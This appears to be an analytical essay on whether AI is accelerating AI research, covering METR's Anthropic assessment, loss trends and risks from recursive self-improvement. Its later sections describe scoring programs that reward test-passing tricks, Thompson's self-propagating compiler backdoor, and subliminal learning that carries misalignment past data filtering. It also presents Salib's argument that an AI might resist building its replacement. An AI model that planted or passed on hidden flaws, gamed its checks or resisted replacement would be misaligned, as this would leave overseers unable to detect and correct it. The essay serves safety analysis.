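More compute can also make an existing invention more valuable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess is that software becomes ten times as efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet Ho notes that their designs are not very different.

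One explanation is better training data. The other is that some innovations help large models much more than small ones. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a very small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. Extending the trend to a run of 10²³ calculations gives an efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, mostly from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

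If this is how most software progress happened, estimates of *r* count gains from buying more chips as gains from research. An AI that takes over the research with a fixed amount of compute would then make much slower progress than the historical record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outrun the available training compute. The models would then improve only when the company bought more chips.

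*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. That assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone. The experiments with transformers are better evidence, but their runs used at most 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure of 20,000 depends on the trend continuing up to runs 100,000 times larger.

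In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but expects its effect to be small. In his made-up example, a company's new model uses three times as much compute as the previous year's model. Matching the new model with last year's algorithms would take 3.3 times as much compute as it used, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. The company then tests them at last year's scale and finds that they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

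In this example, *r* falls by about a quarter, which would bring an estimate of 1.2 below 1, though Davidson and Houlden had already made a larger cut for fixed training compute. The correction is small only if a company compares its algorithms every year or so. Over ten years, training compute grows far more, and the old inventions gain much more from it.

Recent progress at Anthropic is hard to explain by larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of models' abilities in recent years. He disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet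 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which the experiments comparing transformers with older networks didn't cover.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because companies use most of their research compute for experiments, not for training the models they release. By one Epoch estimate, final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company can therefore find better algorithms without larger final runs, but still need more and more chips to find them. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared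 with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending goes toward serving customers, but such rapid growth makes it hard to tell how fast algorithms would improve if the number of chips stopped rising.

Sceptics and supporters disagree less about the odds than you would expect from their arguments. Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks, but he still gives about a 15% chance that software improves 100,000-fold within a year. That probability is within Forethought's range for a similar event.

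### What to measure

To estimate *r* properly, a company would have to test old and new algorithms with the same training compute, as Davidson proposes, and then divide the growth in efficiency by the growth in research input. It would also need to know how much it spends on people, experiments and running AI researchers.

These shares can greatly affect the estimate of *r*. Suppose a company spends 30% of its research budget on people, 60% on experiments and 10% on running AI researchers, and that these inputs grow 2-fold, 3-fold and 100-fold in a year. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth rate by its share of spending, which in this case gives nearly fourfold growth in total research input. If software becomes six times as efficient over the same year, *r* is about 1.35. Leaving out the AI researchers would raise the estimate to about 1.9.

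Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute by giving research teams random amounts of each, using AI workers instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

But doubling the number of researchers wouldn't be enough to find *ρ*. In Forethought's formula, doubling raises the pace by 41% with *ρ* = 0, 40% with *ρ* = −0.2 and 38% with *ρ* = −0.4, and no survey could detect such small differences. With 100 times as much labour, the pace would be 10, 6 or 4 times as fast, respectively, and an experiment might detect those differences. Companies can add that much labour only with AI workers that are good enough to do the research.

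Some of the necessary data may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI and how companies divide their compute. But the most useful figures are commercial secrets. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

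## Evidence of acceleration inside AI companies

AI already does much of the work at AI companies, so their records should show whether it speeds up AI research. Three claims need separate evidence: that AI helps people do AI research, that this help has raised the overall pace of AI progress, and that faster progress produces better AI, which speeds up progress again. If researchers wrote code four times as fast but spent the saved time waiting for experiments, only the first claim would be true. If AI raised the pace only once, the first two would be true but not the third.

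### What Claude does at Anthropic

Claude wrote only a few percent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase before the company released Claude Code, a tool for writing and running code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the number of lines merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times its 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. The company added that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

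Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

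Claude can also plan experiments within a problem that people have chosen. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a question from AI safety research, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

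According to Anthropic, Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. The company tested a small part of this ability using 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had chosen a poor next step. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed their own next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated Opus 4.5's proposal better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. The increase suggests that Claude's judgement is improving, but the figures don't show that it is better than researchers' judgement, because Anthropic picked only moments when people had chosen badly.

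### Feeling faster and being faster

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was four times as much, though the company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly decided whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. In its report on a later survey, METR (2026) put the average overestimate at 40 percentage points and warned that surveys have generally shown larger productivity gains than experiments.

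The slowdown result is out of date, because the trial used much weaker models and many of the developers had little practice with them. When METR tried to repeat the trial, between 30% and 50% of developers said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR (2026) therefore considered its new estimate of the benefit probably too low. For example, suppose AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other five, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will measure a saving of only 14%.

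Developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that it helps them. Together with Claude's results on experiments that people specified, this leaves little doubt that AI now helps with AI research, but how much it helps is much less certain.

### From lines of code to faster research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the benefit of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code in terms of researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's effective working speed. An uplift of 3 is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast.

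Kwa's simplest model treats research as a combination of coding and other work, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. If coding used to take up a share *β* of researchers' time and they now produce *M* times as much code, the uplift is *M*^*β*. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the uplift is about 2.8. He chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median guess of the people he asked, and he assumed that AI helps only with code.

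The pace of research rises by less than researcher uplift, because AI research also needs compute. Kwa used a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.8 therefore speeds up R&D by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Kwa tested how much the answer depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work by varying the elasticity of substitution between the two. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up their coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. A smaller speed-up is enough if extra code is a good substitute, because researchers then spend more time coding.

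| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. It falls somewhat, to between 2.3 and 2.7, if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code.

A more serious objection is that each line of code may do less than it used to. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to about 2. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times its old level, yet the figure rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter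 and eight times in the one after.

Some of the new code may also be barely useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes aren't worth four years of an engineer's normal work. People may also write more code because AI has made coding fun.

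These objections can add up. Suppose AI uses 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and half of the remaining code is worthless. Useful code then rises 2.7-fold, the uplift is 1.6 and the R&D acceleration is only 1.3. Kwa thinks discounts this large are unlikely, and his best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, but he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. But if AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift in his simplest model rises to 3.2. Counting code can't settle whether AI progress has sped up, because the code's value is uncertain and affects the estimate more than the formula does.

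### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct approach is to measure how quickly the finished models improve. METR did this in 2026, with access to Anthropic's internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and did the work of 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis.

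METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
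| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its earlier pace, making almost two years' worth of progress in one year. METR found a lower figure when it included other developers, and offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, so a comparison across companies would hide some of its progress.

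METR guessed that AI is responsible for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would then account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the rise, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. Compute for experiments may have contributed, since Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown very fast. METR also thought other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025.

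METR found that the AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life", early indications that it might soon be able to.

Readers can examine the benchmark estimate but not the main evidence about its cause, because Anthropic removed key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

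### Other explanations for the speed-up

METR's benchmark estimate depends on where the faster progress began and whether it was gradual. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. He argues that the scores of unreleased models, which METR included, rule this out.

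In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a smaller acceleration, with scores rising 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, not to help from AI. So if part of the measured acceleration is that jump, AI has raised the pace by less than METR's main estimate suggests.

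The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause in a late-2026 comment on the 2024 thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was later to get the full benefit of the same method. This could also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, because OpenAI had already raised the industry's pace during the earlier period.

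Anthropic's pace has stayed high for a year, but that doesn't refute nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much with research. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several measures of ability around the release of reasoning models. It warned that work whose results are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic, and two independent kinds of evidence support this. Its researchers get substantial help from AI, and its models have been improving faster while that help has grown. But the public evidence is compatible with anything from a modest increase in pace to more than a doubling, and METR's figure of 80% is based largely on evidence that others can't check.

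### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches it when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI's part in the research, not from more compute or other inputs.

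In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was "well short of" such a doubling. In the public version of its August risk report, it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

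METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, which it thought did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the risk, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

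Early in November, Anthropic told investors in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The claim is therefore partly a forecast rather than a measurement of a doubling that has already happened, but it deserves some weight because Anthropic has more relevant data than anyone else.

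### How much faster researchers would have to work

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She also argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more, perhaps tenfold. Her argument has three steps.

The estimate starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better software. Suppose training compute and the software gain each used to double once a year, so effective compute doubled twice a year. If effective compute then doubled four times a year while training compute still doubled only once, software would have to account for the other three doublings. Software progress would be three times as fast as before, although overall progress would be only twice as fast. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but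 uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so the pace of software progress is proportional to the square root of each. If compute doesn't grow faster than before, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

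Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers still grows at about the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift is about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain. An uplift of 10 would be as if Anthropic's researchers lived through ten days for every day outside, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many researchers.

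Cotra's result is very sensitive to the starting figure. The table below follows her first two steps, assuming that software used to contribute half of all progress:

| Overall pace due to AI | Pace of software progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 4 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

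If AI caused 80% of a rise to 1.9 times the old pace, the table's row for 1.7 applies. At the low end of METR's estimates, the necessary uplift is modest. Kwa's uplift of 2.8 would raise the overall pace by a factor of about 1.3 on Cotra's assumptions, compared with 1.8 on his own, mainly because his formula doesn't count training compute as a separate source of progress.

Staff at Anthropic informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. This is weak support, because developers in METR's trial judged their own speed badly. AI could also have sped up progress without making labour faster, for example by producing better training data or making experiments cheaper to run. A smaller uplift would then account for the same progress.

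### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence. After pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A related measure, perplexity, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4 and its loss is about 1.39.

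In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same code from the company's codebase, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The typical probability the models gave to the right token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The estimated speedup ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

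The change is striking because equal increases in compute usually bring smaller and smaller improvements in loss. But a loss that falls seven times as fast doesn't mean AI progress is seven times as fast, because no one knows how much research ability a given fall in loss brings. The data also don't show how much of the work AI did.

In another LessWrong comment, the pseudonymous gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that people could have produced most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply its accumulated ideas and quickly move to larger training runs with the compute it already had. Outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months,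 so there was time for more runs, possibly overlapping, in the five or six months after Spud. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this account, but considers it the one that other explanations have to improve on.

Anthropic's data fit this account fairly well. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. A company that has fallen behind its own trend can improve unusually fast while it catches up. However, the two companies measured loss on different text, so the curves aren't directly comparable.

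Measures of what finished models can do don't show the same break. The Epoch Capabilities Index didn't begin to rise faster in early 2026, and neither did METR's own index, MCI, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In a research note on 5 December, METR suggested that this is because models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing longer answers, in which they can reason, check their work and try again. Both indices let models write at length, so a model can score higher even if its loss has hardly changed.

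*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan reports the same pattern at Anthropic. OpenAI may therefore have improved its models mostly through reinforcement learning while its loss was flat, and more through pretraining in 2026. The loss would then show a sharp break even if overall ability kept rising at much the same rate. METR presents its explanation as a possibility, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

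The loss data are good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026. They add little to the case that AI caused the improvement, because a backlog of human research could have produced the same curve.

### Whether the acceleration feeds on itself

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's data show that the acceleration would continue without more people or compute. METR's main analysis compares one period with another, so it can show that progress sped up after October 2025, but not that it has kept speeding up since. A year of scores from a few models is too little data to distinguish a steady new pace from a slowly rising one.

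Estimates of Anthropic's speed-up rose during the autumn. Mowshowitz lists estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7, from the documentation for two Claude models, followed by METR's 1.9. But the analysts kept adding newer models to the data, so the estimates may have risen because the analysts had better information about the same change of pace.

Progress could stay steady even with feedback. If ideas are getting harder to find, as Cotra's last step assumes, research input must keep growing to prevent a slowdown. Increasing help from AI could supply that growth, which is the *r* = 1 case in the simple model, but so could extra compute and staff, and AI companies have been adding both. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which in Greenblatt's formula multiplies total research input by about 1.6 even if AI gives researchers no additional help.

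Cotra writes in the essay's subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". METR's finding that the pace doubled doesn't show that acceleration compounds, but it makes that possibility harder to dismiss. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks. The next year of scores will be a better test. If the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, Anthropic's models should improve faster in 2027 than in 2026, by more than growth in compute and staff can explain.

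## What successors inherit, and why people fear losing oversight

An AI that helps build its successor affects the successor's goals as well as its abilities. It may write the practice tasks, score the attempts and choose the training examples. Suppose it writes a scoring program that gives full marks to any code that passes a few tests, even if the code does nothing else. The successor learns to pass the tests instead of doing the task. When it writes the scoring programs for the next model, it may count the same trick as success.

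People make this kind of mistake too. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of environments during reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent cases of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what people intended). If AI systems build the environments, people have to find such faults in work they didn't do.

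I. J. Good predicted that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile. In a long series of machines that each build the next, every machine has to be docile.

### How small risks add up

If each generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a serious flaw in its goals that nobody corrects and all later generations inherit, the chance that a series has such a flaw after *n* generations is 1 − 0.99^*n*. After ten generations, this is about 9.6%.

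| Chance of an uncorrected flaw in each generation | Chance after 10 generations | Chance after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% |

The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every generation and doesn't depend on whether other generations failed. Neither assumption is very realistic. A company will probably use similar tests each time, and if they can detect a flaw once, they can probably detect it again. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests can't detect some flaw, and that if they can't, the flaw appears in the first generation. The risk is then 5% after one generation and still 5% after twenty, instead of 64%.

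The risk per generation could also grow, because more capable systems may be harder to check. If it starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each generation, the total risk after ten generations is about 43%, compared with 9.6% if it stays at 1%.

The ability to repair a flaw after missing it once matters most. Suppose each sound generation has a 5% chance of producing a flawed successor. The chance that the twentieth generation is flawed is about 64% if flaws are never repaired, but about 9% if people find and remove half of the existing flaws in each later generation. Repair works only if people keep looking for flaws and a flawed system lets them change it.

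If a thorough check of a new model takes three months and each generation takes a year, a company can finish the check before it uses the model to build another. If each generation takes a month, the company has to wait, use a model that it hasn't finished checking, or let AI do more of the checking.

This has already begun with code. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to the company's code. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Human engineers had missed all of these bugs. But if the same model writes and reviews the code, it may make a mistake and then overlook it for the same reason.

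### A flaw that is absent from the source code

Compilers provide the clearest precedent for a flaw that passes unnoticed from one generation to the next. Ken Thompson described such a flaw in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson started with a harmless example. In C, a programmer can write \v for a vertical tab, a character the computer stores as the number 11. A compiler has to translate \v into 11. Someone can write 11 in the compiler's source code, compile it, and then change the source code so that it defines \v as \v. The existing compiler already contains the number and puts it into the next compiler. Every later compiler in the series will contain it too, although 11 no longer appears in the source code. Thompson thought this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

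A flaw can persist in the same way. Thompson changed a compiler so that it translated one particular program wrongly and, whenever it translated its own source code, added the same flaw to the new compiler. He could then restore the original source code, and anyone who read it would find nothing wrong, yet every compiler built with the flawed one would have the flaw.

GCC's comparison of successive stages can't detect this, because the flaw is part of the fixed point.

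David A. Wheeler, a computer security researcher and not the David Wheeler who wrote EDSAC's initial orders, developed a check in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It needs a second compiler from an independent source:

1. The second compiler translates the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a working compiler, though its machine code will differ from the suspect's.
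2. This new compiler translates the same source code again.
3. The tester compares the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

Two correct compilers may produce different machine code in the first step, but both results follow the same source code, so they should produce identical output in the second. If the suspect compiler differs from that output, something in it didn't come from its source code. The second compiler can be slow and even have bugs, as long as those bugs don't affect the result and the compiler doesn't share the hidden flaw. In his 2009 doctoral dissertation, Wheeler used the method on GCC's C compiler and on a small Lisp compiler with a planted flaw, which the check exposed.

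AI development has no equally good check. A compiler's source code specifies what the compiler should do, and a match shows that it does exactly that. Nobody can read a language model's behaviour from its training code and data. Two training runs also rarely produce identical weights, because of random choices and small differences in the order of the arithmetic. Even if they did, a match would only show that the same data had produced the same model, including any flaw that came from the data.

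The nearest substitute would be to train two versions of a successor, each on data prepared by a different, unrelated family of models, and compare how the two versions behave. A trait that appears in only one version might come from the models that prepared its data. But the versions would also differ in many harmless ways, and testers can compare them only in the situations they think of. The model families also wouldn't be fully independent, since most developers train on public text and code that other companies' models helped to write.

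### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data and removing anything that shows a bad trait does not always stop a model from learning that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers in the right format, and trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

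The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. Cloud and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, which is known to make some models behave badly in other ways. They then had this model produce lists of numbers and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student model trained on the lists gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost 10% of the time, including answers that endorsed violence. The original model never did, and students trained on a normal model's numbers did so less than 1% of the time.

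The transfer requires the teacher and the student to have the same or very similar starting weights. When Cloud and colleagues used a teacher from one family of models and a student from another, the trait generally didn't pass to the student. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A rough explanation is that giving the teacher a trait moves its weights in some direction, which slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. A student with the same starting weights can best imitate those small changes by moving its weights in a similar direction, so it acquires the trait too. In a network with different starting weights, the same small changes in the numbers don't correspond to the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a simple version of this. If the student has the same starting weights as the teacher, a small enough step of training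 on any of the teacher's outputs moves it towards the teacher, or at least not away from it.

Later work found that the effect is fairly fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of it to a small number of tokens, at points where teachers with different preferences would have produced different ones. Leaving these tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

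How much this matters for recursive self-improvement depends on how a company makes a successor. If it pretrains a new model from scratch, the condition probably fails, and hidden signals in the old model's output should have little effect. If it trains a new version from the same pretrained model, as companies often do between major releases, the condition holds. The experiments also suggest a precaution similar to Wheeler's, having a model from a different family produce the data. But a successor can always learn traits that are visible in the data, and a faulty scoring program can teach bad behaviour whatever weights the successor started with.

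### Trusting a successor that nobody can predict

Testing covers only a sample of the situations a successor might face, so researchers have also asked whether its maker could have a general reason to trust it. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called this problem Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, in a 2015 paper of that name. People can predict that a much stronger chess program will win, but they can't predict its every move, because anyone who could would play as well as the program does. Similarly, an AI that builds a more capable successor can't work out everything the successor will do, so it has to reason about the successor's choices in general.

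Fallenstein and Soares studied a simple case in which the maker and its successor both use formal proofs. Let *T* be a set of axioms and rules of proof. The successor takes an action only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. The maker also reasons in *T*, and its goal is to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. To do this, it must prove in *T* that if *T* proves an action safe, the action is safe.

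This seems obvious to anyone who trusts *T*, but *T* itself usually can't prove it. The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*", where *φ* is any statement. Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves (□*φ* → *φ*), then *T* proves *φ*.

In words, *T* can prove "if I prove this statement, it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. If *T* could prove this about 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1, and none of its proofs could be trusted. The same limit applies to the statement "this action is safe". The maker can trust the successor's proof only if *T* already proves the action safe, and in general the maker has to find that proof itself. It would then have to do in advance the thinking it wanted the successor to do.

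A maker can avoid this problem by building a successor that uses a weaker set of axioms, because a strong system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would need to give its own successor still weaker axioms. Each generation would be able to prove less than the one before, although the aim was to make them more capable.

Trusting successors too easily causes a different problem. Suppose an AI has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. It reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can leave the job for later. The successor reasons the same way about the next system, and so on, so the button never gets pressed. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox.

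*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Soares and colleagues, offers one partial solution. It describes a method that assigns probabilities to statements instead of requiring proofs, and shows that the method learns to trust its own future judgements. The method is far too slow for practical use, and trusting a later version of the same method is easier than trusting a new design.

Löb's theorem rules out an attractive safety plan, in which the first AI system proves that every later system will reason at least as well and remain safe. People who want assurance about the tenth generation will probably have to check later systems as well as the first. The theorem doesn't prevent an AI from building a better AI. Today's developers use tests rather than proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares chose formal logic as a simplified model.

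### Whether an AI would build its own replacement

The difficulty of trusting a successor might stop an AI, as well as its makers, from building one. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued this in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). People fear AI because it might become more capable than they are and have different goals. A more capable successor would pose the same danger to the AI that built it. If an AI has the goal of curing a disease and can't be sure that a successor would share that goal, it may do better to keep working on the disease than to build the successor.

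Salib's argument applies to an AI that has lasting goals, recognises the danger and can't remove it. An AI that mostly follows people's instructions would build a successor if told to. An AI could also improve itself with little risk to its goals, for instance by speeding up its code or writing better tools. And it may be able to pass on its goals more easily than people can, since it can start from a copy of its own weights. Subliminal learning is some evidence that traits pass easily between such copies.

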